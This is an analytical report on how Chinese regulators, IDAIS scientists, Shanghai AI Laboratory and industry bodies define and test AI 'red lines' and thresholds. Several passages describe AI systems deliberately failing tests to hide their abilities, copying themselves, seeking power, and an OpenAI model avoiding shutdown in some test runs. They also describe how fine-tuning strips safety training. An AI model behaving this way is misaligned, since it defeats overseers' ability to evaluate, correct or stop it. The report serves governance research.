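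The drafters used 不得, the ordinary "must not" of Chinese law, which is enough to establish a prohibition. They did not use *hongxian* (red line) or *dixian* (bottom line).

Some of the categories are very broad. It is unclear, for example, when a joke about an official harms the country's image. But TC260, the standards committee that wrote Framework 1.0, turned the list into a measurable test for companies. Its basic security requirements of February 2024 call for a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and a refusal rate of at least 95%.

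So this flat ban has a threshold, which is odd. A model that answered 20 of 500 questions it should have refused would pass with a 96% refusal rate, even though the law forbids each of those 20 answers. Regulators apparently accept that no developer can make a model refuse every time, and use the pass mark to decide whether the precautions are good enough. The same approach could work for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, if regulators chose a test and a pass mark.

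The measures also have clear enforcement rules. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Providers of services that can influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if a violation is serious or the provider refuses to correct it. The measures are therefore closer to the farmland red line than anything China has proposed abroad on AI.

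#### Companion chatbots

The newer rules cover human-like interactive services, such as chatbots that act as a friend or partner. The CAC and four other bodies, including the Ministry of Public Security, issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest from a state engineering centre.

The CAC's consultation draft of December 2025 repeated the familiar bans on content that endangers national security or spreads obscenity. It would also bar services from encouraging suicide or self-harm, and from using emotional manipulation that damages users' mental health. Providers would not be allowed to design services with the goal of replacing human contact, controlling users' minds or causing addiction. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use emotional companionship services. The final wording may differ.

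These prohibitions protect users' health as well as the state. The regulators were also trying to limit how an AI system behaves towards people, not only the content it produces, because a chatbot could manipulate a lonely user over months without writing anything illegal. Some of the terms would be hard to apply, since a company that wants users to return every day can always say that it aimed for enjoyment and not addiction.

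The draft did include some numerical thresholds, but crossing them would trigger extra duties rather than make a service illegal. A service would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and a provider would need a security assessment once it had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

In the digest's report of the day the rules took effect, a CAC official says that government, companies, society and internet users should all help to keep the online environment healthy. The official does not use the term "red line" or "bottom line", but one remark is weak evidence of how regulators usually explain the rules.

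### Bans on content, guidance on control

On 15 July 2026, the day the companion rules took effect, TC260 invited organisations to help write technical guidance on handling emergencies in AI applications. Companies preparing for an AI system to go wrong will therefore mostly have advice to follow, whereas the law bans them from letting their chatbots spread separatist material.

The 2023 measures also exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The exemption is sensible for a law about harmful content, since nobody outside the laboratory sees what the model writes. But it means the measures don't cover a model that copies itself to other computers or deceives its operators before release. Cybersecurity laws might apply to some of the consequences, but they weren't written to limit a model's capabilities.

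These rules make it less likely that China's proposals to other countries lack red lines because Beijing prefers graded regulation on principle. The 2023 measures endorse tiered management but also list flat bans. Chinese regulators seem most willing to prohibit things that they already know how to recognise and that threaten the Party's authority or cause public anger. A model escaping its developers' control is a newer danger, and there is no agreed test for it. That may explain the milder wording, but the 2022 weapons paper shows that this problem can be overcome.

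In that paper, China described machines that nobody can stop and machines that extend their own abilities beyond what people expected, two dangers that AI scientists also fear. It was willing to consider a treaty only against weapons that have both of these traits, kill indiscriminately, and operate without any human control.

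## Which red lines have Chinese scientists endorsed, and how close are they to the government?

Chinese scientists signed a list of five red lines for AI in Beijing in March 2024, and in September 2025 several of them joined an appeal for governments to agree on binding red lines. The best-known signatories work for state universities and research institutes, and at least two have advised the government on AI. None of them has the power to set policy, and no Chinese ministry signed either text.

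### The five red lines of March 2024

The list came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023 with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, published by Russell's research centre, CHAI, shows that the participants already wanted "clear red lines". Under their proposal, anyone running a system that crossed one would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy.

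The group met again in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) as co-host. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the five red lines, which the signatories describe as non-exhaustive.

The red line on autonomous replication or improvement forbids any system that can copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". It also covers building new systems of similar or greater ability, so a model that trained its own successor could breach it. Because the rule requires assistance as well as approval, a company couldn't comply by approving the work in advance and then letting the model do it alone.

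The red line on power seeking is that no system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". The scientists presumably meant to forbid an AI agent from hiding money for its own later use, but not from renting extra computing time to finish a job, even though that also gives it a little power. Whether cases between these two are "undue" is a matter of judgment.

The red line on weapons rules out systems that "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or that violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. To judge whether an increase is substantial, a tester would have to measure what the model adds to what a chemistry student, for example, can already find with a search engine.

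On cyberattacks, the scientists said no AI system should be able to carry out attacks on its own that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". They gave no figure for a serious loss. A system that carries out a whole attack after a criminal names the target would probably count, while a program that helps a hacker write one piece of code probably wouldn't.

The red line on deception protects the other four. No system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross them. Developers find out whether a model can copy itself mainly by testing it. If the model recognises the test and fails on purpose, they will wrongly conclude that it is safe.

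Three of the five red lines (replication, cyberattacks and deception) concern what a system is able to do. Taken literally, the replication red line would be breached by a model that could copy itself, even if it never did so. This makes inspection easier, because a tester can look for an ability before release, whereas power seeking, as the scientists worded it, shows up only in what a system does. The wording is also very strict, because a company whose model could carry out a serious cyberattack could not defend itself by saying that it had restricted access to the model.

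#### What enforcement the scientists asked for

The Beijing statement doesn't repeat the demand from Oxford for immediate shutdown. It describes a system meant to stop a breach from happening, which would work roughly like this:

1. Governments register AI models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability.
2. Developers demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross the red lines, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.
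3. National regulators adopt requirements that match those of other countries.
4. An international audit determines whether each country's regulations meet the global standard.
5. A country whose regulations fall short loses access to global markets.

Under the second step, the developer must show that a model is safe before it can go on the market, as with medicines. The last step puts pressure on governments because the audit covers a country's rules. A careful company could therefore be penalized if its government's rules are weak.

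The signatories also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

The list does well on the first of the three tests from the farmland case, because it names what it forbids more precisely than China's proposals to other countries do. It has no measurable thresholds, and the signatories acknowledged that researchers still had to make the red lines testable. They described how enforcement should work, but the auditors they had in mind don't exist.

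### What the later meetings changed

The scientists met in Venice in September 2024 to work out how to stop anyone from breaching the Beijing red lines, according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The resulting IDAIS *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) keeps the five red lines by reference. Under it, developers would have to show their own governments that their systems won't cross "red lines such as those defined in" the Beijing statement.

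The main addition was the early-warning threshold, a level of ability at which a model may cross a red line or come close to it. If the red line is that a model must not copy itself to another computer without permission, the threshold might be that it can do so when a tester gives it the passwords. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing. The developer of a model above the threshold would have to write a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Governments could also forbid further training until independent experts approved it.

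The Venice signatories wanted an international body to bring national safety authorities together, and wanted those authorities to commit to reporting incidents and preparing contingency plans. They also called for research into ways to check a developer's claims, including mechanisms built into AI chips. Such methods might eventually let one state check another's declarations about its large training runs. An agreement between China and the United States would probably depend on such checks, as neither is likely to trust the other's declarations.

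The next meeting, in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, was about deception. The signatories wrote that some AI systems had already shown the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' controls. In Beijing 16 months earlier, they had asked for working tests before there was any meaningful risk of a system crossing a red line, and by their own account little time was left to do that.

The term "red line" became more prominent in Shanghai. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the organisers' website, summarises the Shanghai statement as a call for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. As summarised, these red lines apply to a system's actions, whereas most of the Beijing list applied to its capabilities.

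#### London drops the term

The London statement of April 2026 uses the term "threshold" (阈值) instead of "red line". The official Chinese translation contains neither *hongxian* (红线) nor *dixian* (底线). Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) includes the full text in both languages.

The scientists' main worry had also changed, to people who use AI to attack others. They expected that within a year, individuals and groups with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have. They thought some damage was already likely, and they considered biological attacks a slower version of the same problem.

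The signatories wrote that governments and developers should jointly set thresholds for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A model that reached a threshold would have to be tested before release, and the developer might have to delay the release. The signatories wanted a legal compact to fix these thresholds because they did not trust voluntary commitments alone. They added that such delays "are not necessarily permanent". A company could therefore still release a dangerous model after fixing the problems, whereas a red line would forbid the model for as long as it had the dangerous ability.

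For biology, the scientists proposed tiers of oversight modelled on biosafety levels, which sort laboratories by how dangerous their work is. The relevant authorities would get early access to potentially dangerous models. They also wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other genetic material. For open-weight models, they recommended filtering dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data, but admitted that filtering alone is not a lasting solution. TC260 had recommended the same kind of filtering for weapons in general in Framework 1.0.

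Replication, power seeking and deception are missing. Loss of control appears only near the end, among the future risks for which cyberattacks should serve as a warning.

(The Chinese translation also changes the stakes. The English has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.)

The signatories may still have supported red lines. They had met to discuss attacks by people, so they had little reason to forbid models from copying themselves. But they could have proposed outright bans on the most dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, as they had in Beijing, and they chose triggers and tiers instead. One possible reason is that, if the danger is less than a year away, a delay that governments can impose soon may be worth more than a ban that takes years to negotiate.

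### The Global Call

The Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations on 22 September 2025, between the Shanghai and London meetings. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed it by then, according to the campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The non-profits French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society organised it with Russell's centre at Berkeley.

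The signatories urge governments to agree internationally on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, and to make sure these are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". On its own website, Global Call for AI Red Lines suggests a less ambitious timetable, in which 2026 could end with a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a statement by a group of ministers launching them.

In late November 2026, a working agreement still looked very unlikely. The US-China dialogue had produced no prohibitions, and the talks on autonomous weapons, which the campaign gives as an example of where a red line could be drawn, were due to continue for two more years.

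Signing the Call is a smaller commitment than signing the Beijing statement, because the campaign doesn't endorse any particular red lines. Its website only gives examples, including a ban on AI systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation and a ban on using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. The organisers note that their answers may not reflect the views of every signatory, so the Chinese signatories have not necessarily opposed mass surveillance.

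Chinese signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines include Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, who appear among the prominent signatories on the campaign's main page. Its *Individual Signatories* list also includes Huang Tiejun, the chairman of BAAI; Tang Jie, the founder of the AI company Z.ai; Liang Zheng and Zhan Xianyuan of Tsinghua; and Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety organisation Concordia AI.

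The Chinese organisations BAAI, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the Shanghai AI Research Institute and Z.ai also signed. Z.ai builds its own large models, so the red lines would restrict what it does. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a different body from the Shanghai AI Research Institute, is not on the list, although it helped host the Shanghai meeting.

### Who the signatories are

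All five scientists below signed the Global Call. The last column leaves out the Shanghai statement because the dialogues' website doesn't reliably show who signed it.

| Scientist | Main posts | Advisory roles | IDAIS statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao (姚期智) | Dean of Tsinghua's computer science institute and its College of AI; dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | None listed | Oxford, Beijing, Venice, London |
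| Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤) | Professor and founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research; former president of Baidu | None listed | Oxford, Beijing, Venice, London |
| Xue Lan (薛澜) | Dean of Schwarzman College and director of the Institute for AI International Governance, both at Tsinghua | Head of the state expert committee on AI governance when it issued its 2019 principles | Beijing, Venice |
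| Zeng Yi (曾毅) | Head of an AI ethics centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences; dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Member of the same state committee; member of the UN's advisory body on AI | Oxford, Beijing, Venice |
| Huang Tiejun (黄铁军) | Chairman of BAAI; professor at Peking University | None listed | Beijing |

Reports often describe scientists like these as "government-linked". The term can cover very different kinds of influence: working for the state, formally advising it, or holding an office with the power to make decisions.

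#### State employment

All five have posts at state institutions, since Tsinghua and Peking are public universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences is a state body. Those posts are weak evidence that their views reflect government policy. Russell also works for a public university, and his signature doesn't represent the position of the state of California. The comparison isn't exact, because the Communist Party supervises Chinese universities closely and could punish a professor who embarrassed it. But its power to stop professors from speaking doesn't mean it approves everything they sign.

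#### Formal advice

Xue has the clearest advisory link to the government. He headed the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee when it wrote the eight principles of 2019, and Zeng was a member. Such a committee can suggest ideas to a ministry, but the ministry can ignore them. Zeng's seat on the UN body let him contribute to advice for the United Nations but gave him no authority in China.

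Zeng has also argued for red lines in his own research. In a paper on existential risk from AI, Zeng, Guan and colleagues call it crucial to set clear red lines to constrain both advanced AI systems and the people behind them.

Zhang is a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, but this is chiefly an academic honour.

#### Power to decide

None of the five holds a government office with the power to make or veto national AI policy. The signatory who came closest to holding such an office is Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. The dialogues' website lists no current post for her.

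A serving official can sign such a statement if the government is comfortable with it. Ong Chen Hui, a senior executive at Singapore's media and communications regulator, signed the Venice statement. The website does not list a comparable post for any Chinese signatory of the Beijing or Venice statement.

#### In what capacity did they sign?

The Global Call has separate forms for individuals and organisations, and it lists all five scientists as individuals. It gives their posts, which identifies them without committing their employers, although it doesn't use the phrase "personal capacity". Tsinghua, where Yao, Zhang and Xue work, is not among the listed organisations.

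Huang and Zeng differ in that the institutes they lead also signed. BAAI's signature probably matters most. The science ministry and the city of Beijing supported its founding in 2018, and its managers would probably not have signed if they had expected either to object.

### Does a signature mean that the government agrees?

There is a reasonable case that these signatures have some official significance. Yao and Zhang have signed four IDAIS statements in under three years and kept their posts, and Tsinghua University publicised the latest one in *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The authorities tightly control public speech on security, so they could have stopped the signings and the publicity if they had wanted to.

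On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", according to the organisers' report, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). A press report quoted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* took the officials' presence as a signal of "tacit official endorsement". The scientists met senior officials again after the Shanghai meeting in July 2025.

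The day after that meeting ended, Shanghai's executive vice-mayor, Wu Wei, and the head of a centre under China's economic planning agency spoke at a session on AI safety at the World AI Conference. Yao, Bengio and their fellow Turing laureate Geoffrey Hinton attended, according to *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

Officials seem to share some of the scientists' worries. In September 2026, TC260 identified deception and autonomous disobedience as risks of AI models, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a survey by MIRI, an American AI safety institute.

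But the evidence on the meetings is thin. The report of enthusiasm comes from the organisers, who had an interest in a warm reception and neither name nor quote the officials. They also say that the discussion focused on the need for international cooperation, which China supports in all its proposals. An official could be enthusiastic about that without accepting any ban. By the organisers' account, the scientists had already agreed on their statement when they met the officials, so the government didn't negotiate it. The organisers mention no reaction to the statement that the scientists presented at the Shanghai meeting.

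The campaign behind the Global Call counts Premier Li Qiang among the leaders who have voiced support for "binding international guardrails on AI", but doesn't quote him. The Action Plan, which China presented at the 2025 conference where Li spoke, contains no binding rules.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, both signed the Global Call, but neither company is on the list of organisations. It would be wrong to infer from Pachocki's signature that OpenAI had accepted binding red lines. Inferring the Chinese government's position from a Tsinghua dean's signature would be even less justified, because a dean has far less say over what the government does than Pachocki has over what OpenAI does.

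Governments can also have good reasons to let scientists say what they won't say themselves. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the dialogues with Pugwash, a conference that brought Soviet and Western scientists together to discuss nuclear weapons during the Cold War and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Scientists are useful in unofficial talks like these partly because they don't speak for the state. A government can hear what the other side might accept, and disown the result if it doesn't like it.

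The signatures are decent evidence that Beijing tolerates the idea of red lines and is willing to hear about it, but weak evidence that it agrees. If a named official or a ministry endorsed even one of the five red lines, that would be stronger evidence of agreement than signatures from another dozen professors.

Xue's record shows how much the setting can affect what a scientist endorses. The committee he headed set out no red lines in its 2019 principles, but at a meeting of scientists in 2024 he signed a list of five. Advances in AI may have changed his mind, but he was also speaking as a scholar in 2024, and the government did not need to approve the wording.

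## Do state-backed laboratories and industry bodies turn red lines into thresholds?

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has turned several of the scientists' red lines into limits that a developer can test a model against. It recommends suspending a model that crosses one, and in July 2025 it reported that none of the models it had tested did. Chinese companies have also signed safety commitments, but the latest version contains no red line and no promise to stop. Both the limits and the commitments are voluntary.

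### Red lines, yellow lines and zones

The laboratory published its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 with the safety organisation Concordia AI. They meant it as an example for other developers to adopt, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). A second version followed in July 2026. (It is a separate document from TC260's Framework 2.0, despite the shared version number.)

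The second version's main terms reappear in a companion document, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Concordia AI wrote with the AI company Z.ai. It defines red lines as unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines as early-warning indicators. A model should reach a yellow line before a red one, which gives its developer time to strengthen the safeguards.

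The yellow line goes back to *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a paper named after the idea that safety should rise in step with capability, like a 45-degree line on a graph. Models below the yellow line would need only basic testing, and those above it much stronger assurance. The line closely resembles the early-warning threshold that the IDAIS scientists had proposed in Venice three months earlier, so their statement may well have been one of its sources.

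The second version specifies red lines for cyberattacks, biological threats, chemical threats, large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The scientists' Beijing list also included weapons and cyberattacks, but not persuasion. Its other three red lines, on replication, power seeking and deception, would presumably come under loss of control.

A developer places each model in one of three zones. The table shows what should follow, in general and for open-weight models.

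| Zone | In general | For an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Deploy with standard measures | Publish the weights with documentation and watch for reported problems |
| Yellow | Strengthen safeguards and obtain authorisation | Restrict or stage the release, for example to vetted researchers first |
| Red | Restrict development and deployment | Suspend or postpone the release until testers have re-evaluated the model |

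The red zone has a stated consequence, unlike the highest of the five risk levels in TC260's Framework 2.0. That consequence, a suspension "pending re-evaluation", is weaker than a ban because it can end once the developer has reduced the risk, much like the delays the scientists proposed in London in 2026.

### From a threat to a test result

Biological weapons show how the method works, and where it depends on judgment. A developer would go through roughly these steps:

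1. Describe the threat, such as a small group that wants to obtain and spread a dangerous pathogen but lacks the training.
2. Find the red line for it. In the 2025 version this was "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents".
3. Work out which abilities would make the difference. Tse and colleagues call these bottleneck capabilities, because the group fails without them.
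4. Test the model for them. The 2025 version prescribes WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biological knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical skills in biology research.
5. Combine the results with the setting in which people will use the model and the kinds of people who might misuse it, and choose a zone.
6. Apply the measures for that zone, and test again after any material change to the model, its training data, its tools or the way it is released.

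The fifth step, deciding how high a WMDP-Bio score counts as lowering the barrier, is the hardest. A high score shows that a model can answer questions about dangerous biology. The red line is about whether a person with no training would succeed in a laboratory with the model's help, which the score doesn't show.

Suppose a company's new model matches trained biologists on both tests. If the company runs the model on its own servers, it can check who its users are, block dangerous questions and watch for abuse, so it might reasonably put the model in the yellow zone. If it publishes the weights, it loses all three controls, and the model could fall in the red zone with the same scores.

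Tse and colleagues accept this consequence and argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of ability than a model that stays on a company's servers. They also consider what they call societal resilience, which is how well a society can withstand the harm. For instance, a model's knowledge of pathogens is less dangerous if companies that sell synthetic DNA have to screen their orders.

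Tse and colleagues want developers to weigh all this in one overall judgment, without a separate test for each part. The same model could then be above the threshold in one society and below it in another. This is sensible risk analysis, but it makes the threshold very hard for an outsider to check. It also suits open-weight models badly, because publishing the weights releases them to every society at once, including those with no DNA screening. A cautious developer would have to set the threshold for the least prepared country, but Tse and colleagues don't propose this.

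The framework does well on the first of the three tests from the farmland case, because it names the harms it is meant to prevent. It also has something like a threshold, although one that depends partly on judgment. Enforcement relies on the developer, who tests the model, chooses the zone and decides whether to stop.

### When the developer can't take the model back

Much of what a developer should do in the yellow zone depends on keeping control of the model. The second version's measures include checking customers' identities, restricting the model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where people use it, none of which work on a downloaded copy.

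The safeguards inside the model don't last well either. An attacker can undo safety training with a few harmful examples, and can get the model to write them. Some developers try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge after training, but researchers have reversed this by training the model further on as few as ten unrelated examples. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better, though retrieval still leaves a gap.

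Tse and colleagues therefore place most of the effort before a model's release. They recommend that testers retrain the model and strip its safeguards, as a criminal would, and then assess the resulting version. An ordinary test, in which testers ask the model questions and read its answers, shows only the minimum that a determined attacker could get out of it.

Tse and colleagues also recommend comparing a new model with what is already available, because publishing it adds little risk if criminals can get the same help from existing tools. This is reasonable for a single release, but it lets a developer justify releasing more dangerous models as its competitors do. Tse and colleagues see part of this problem. They warn that small increases in risk can add up even when each release looks acceptable, and ask developers to review the trend periodically. A red line that stayed fixed whatever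 competitors did would address the problem more directly.

Tse and colleagues give Z.ai's release of its GLM-5.3 model as a practical example. Citing the risk of misuse, the company first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then widened access, and published the full weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. The company announced this in August 2026, three months before the companion document came out. So at least one large Chinese developer has, by its own account, held back weights on safety grounds. But the company itself decided when to release them, and Tse and colleagues don't report which zone it thought the model was in.

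If testers discover only after publication that an open-weight model belongs in the red zone, nobody can suspend it. Tse and colleagues say the response must then come from the websites that host models and the companies that build on them.

Their bibliography also lists TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, with a CAC web address and the date 14 September 2026, which suggests that the third edition expected that month did appear. But their text refers to the same entry as Framework 2.0, so it isn't clear which edition they are describing. They say TC260 wants model providers and open-source communities to specify prohibited uses of open-weight models, so TC260 would not set those prohibitions itself.

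### What the laboratory found

The laboratory's first evaluation, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covered seven risk areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research and development, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. Every model was in the green or yellow zone.

No model crossed a yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were also in the green zone for self-replication and deception, except for some reasoning models. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion because they influenced people effectively enough. The testers couldn't rule out that most models also belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and said that a firmer answer would need more detailed work on the threats. Even the people who wrote the framework evidently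 found it difficult to assign zones from test scores.

The persuasion result also shows that a yellow line has little effect by itself. Models in the yellow zone are supposed to have stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, but the laboratory was testing other companies' models and had no power to make those companies comply.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) published version 1.5 of the evaluation in February 2026. It covers five areas and adds more complex cyberattack scenarios and a test of self-replication with limited resources. The five areas do not include biological and chemical risks, although the testers had been least sure about those in 2025.

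The laboratory acknowledges methodological constraints that may affect the accuracy of its results. More generally, advanced models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, as Tse and colleagues point out. The finding that no model had crossed a red line is therefore decent evidence of how the 2025 models performed in those tests, but weaker evidence of what they could do, and little evidence about the more capable models that followed.

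In studies from late 2024 onwards, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed that some AI models had already crossed a self-replication red line. The red line is meant to guard against a model that escapes its developers and keeps itself running when they try to stop it, and critics objected that what the researchers counted as self-replication fell well short of this.

The laboratory's 2025 result also conflicts with the Fudan claim, probably in part because the two research groups meant different things by a model crossing the red line on replication. A regulator who wanted to enforce that red line would first have to define what counts as crossing it.

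### What companies have promised

The main industry commitments come from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. CAICT issued the first version in December 2024 through an industry alliance whose secretariat it runs. By January 2026, 22 companies had signed, according to CAICT's 2026 report on AI safety governance in industry, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*.

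CAICT presented an expanded version, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, at the World AI Conference in July 2025. Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and an institute for the electronics industry joined CAICT on stage. IT之家 published the full text in Chinese and English, and reported that the framework adds international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks to the 2024 version.

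In a short addition on frontier risks, companies promise to study more closely how people might abuse AI systems in "frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in high-risk scenarios. The text doesn't specify the fields or scenarios. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reads the clause as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse, which seems about right. The clause is about what people do with AI, and the commitments don't mention loss of control (*shikong*).

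Neither *hongxian* (red line) nor *dixian* (bottom line) appears in the Chinese text. The nearest term is 基线 (baseline), the engineering word for a minimum standard. In both the Chinese and the official English versions, companies promise to set their own "security and safety risk baselines". The English describes these baselines as "realistic", while the Chinese wording is 符合实际需求 (suited to actual needs).

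The companies also promise to have specialists attack their models before releasing or updating them, a practice called red-teaming. But they don't promise to withhold a model that does badly. By contrast, the mostly Western companies that made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they can't keep its risks below them.

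Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework under which a developer should suspend a model that crosses a red line and, in the same month, helped present industry commitments that contain neither red lines nor a provision for suspension. The most likely explanation is that the laboratory could make its own framework as strict as it liked, while the commitments had to be acceptable to the companies that would sign them.

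#### What the companies have disclosed

In July 2025, 18 companies published accounts of how they were keeping the 2024 commitments. CAICT counts 43 practices on its website, including how companies organise safety teams, set risk baselines, attack their own models and respond to emergencies. The commitments cover six areas, but the companies average between two and three practices each.

The companies chose what to report. CAICT suggests that future testing could check whether the disclosures are true, which implies that nobody was doing so systematically when it wrote the report. Publishing the disclosures is still useful because a journalist or competitor can compare a company's account with what it does.

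### "Red line" as a word for compliance

CAICT's report often uses the term "red line", usually joined to "bottom line" as 底线红线. CAICT and more than 30 other organisations run a safety test for large models, and its three main categories are 底线红线, data security and social ethics.

In another passage, CAICT describes the test as covering content safety, data security and the ethics of technology. This list is very similar to the earlier one, but has "content safety" in place of "bottom lines and red lines". CAICT adds that the test helps companies hold the bottom line and red line of compliance (合规底线与红线). In this setting, then, a red line is mostly a limit on what a model may write, of the kind that China's 2023 measures on generative AI already enforce.

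CAICT separates frontier risks from these lines in its advice to developers. Under "red lines and bottom lines", it tells companies to set safety goals for what they intend their AI to do, citing Alibaba's compliance points for personal information, content, model security and intellectual property as an example. Under "frontier risks", it tells companies to decide how much risk they will accept, citing OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which grades dangerous abilities.

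The paper covers the dangers that worry the IDAIS scientists. It cites an experiment by Palisade Research, an American safety group, in which OpenAI's o3 model avoided being shut down in 7 of 100 runs, and it describes the scientists' Shanghai statement as a call for red lines on AI behaviour. But it doesn't tell companies to stop at any particular level of such behaviour. 红线 in a Chinese industry document can refer to a model that escapes control or to one that produces banned content, so it is worth checking which is meant.

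#### The Fudan centre's report

A research centre at Fudan University comes closer to the scientists' language. In its report for the 2026 World AI Conference, *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, Yao Xu and colleagues (2026) call security risks a "bottom-line issue" that the international community must safeguard. They add that capacity building, inclusive development and access to the technology are becoming more prominent on the agenda. They treat the bottom line as settled and write mainly about development.

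The same report, by researchers at a Chinese state university writing about global rules, also calls for "drawing clear red lines on security issues" while countries set aside their differences on development. But the sentence doesn't specify what the red lines should forbid, and "security" probably translates *anquan*, which can also mean "safety".

The Fudan researchers favour an open network of cooperation, yet they also ask for red lines. A preference for open and inclusive governance therefore doesn't by itself rule out prohibitions, which weakens it as an explanation for why China's proposals to other countries have no red lines. The researchers may want more countries to help decide what the red lines should be.

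### Who stands behind the thresholds

| Body | Standing | Role | Whom its text binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed nonprofit research institute | Wrote the framework with Concordia AI; tests models | Nobody |
| Concordia AI | Independent social enterprise, by its own description | Co-wrote the framework and the open-weight companion | Nobody |
| Z.ai | Company that grew out of research at Tsinghua | Co-wrote the companion | Nobody, although Z.ai can apply it to its own models |
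| CAICT | Research institute under a ministry | Leads the industry commitments | Signatories, by their own promise |
| Fudan centre | Part of a public university | Published the July 2026 report | Nobody |

State backing gives these bodies access to officials and companies, but it doesn't give their thresholds legal force. The laboratory can't stop Alibaba from releasing a model in the red zone, and CAICT describes its commitments as self-discipline.

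CAICT has a more formal route, because it is leading work on an industry standard for managing the risks of AI systems. The standard will set requirements for companies' organisation, processes and risk controls. Chinese industry standards are normally voluntary too, but regulators and customers can ask companies to meet them. If CAICT wrote the laboratory's red and yellow lines into such a standard, companies would have a practical reason to test whether their models cross them. But as CAICT describes it, the standard is about whether a company has a sound process, and a company with a sound process could still decide to release a dangerous model.

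## How much of the scientists' red lines has reached state documents?

None of the five red lines that scientists proposed in Beijing in March 2024 appears as a prohibition in China's main AI documents. The two AI Safety Governance Frameworks name four of the five dangers as risks. The Initiative, the Action Plan and Xi Jinping's speech of July 2026 cover them only in broad phrases such as "human control" and "misuse". Chinese officials share some of the scientists' concerns, but there is little evidence that these concerns came from the scientists' list.

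### The red lines, document by document

In the table, "named as a risk" means a document identifies the danger specifically, and "covered only in general terms" means a broader phrase would include it. No entry fit the other two possible marks, "prohibited" and "absent".

| Red line of March 2024 | Initiative (2023) | Framework 1.0 (2024) | Framework 2.0 (2025) | Action Plan (2025) | Xi's speech (July 2026) |
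|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying or improving itself | Covered only in general terms | Named as a risk | Named as a risk | Covered only in general terms | Covered only in general terms |
| Seeking power | Covered only in general terms | Named as a risk | Named as a risk | Covered only in general terms | Covered only in general terms |
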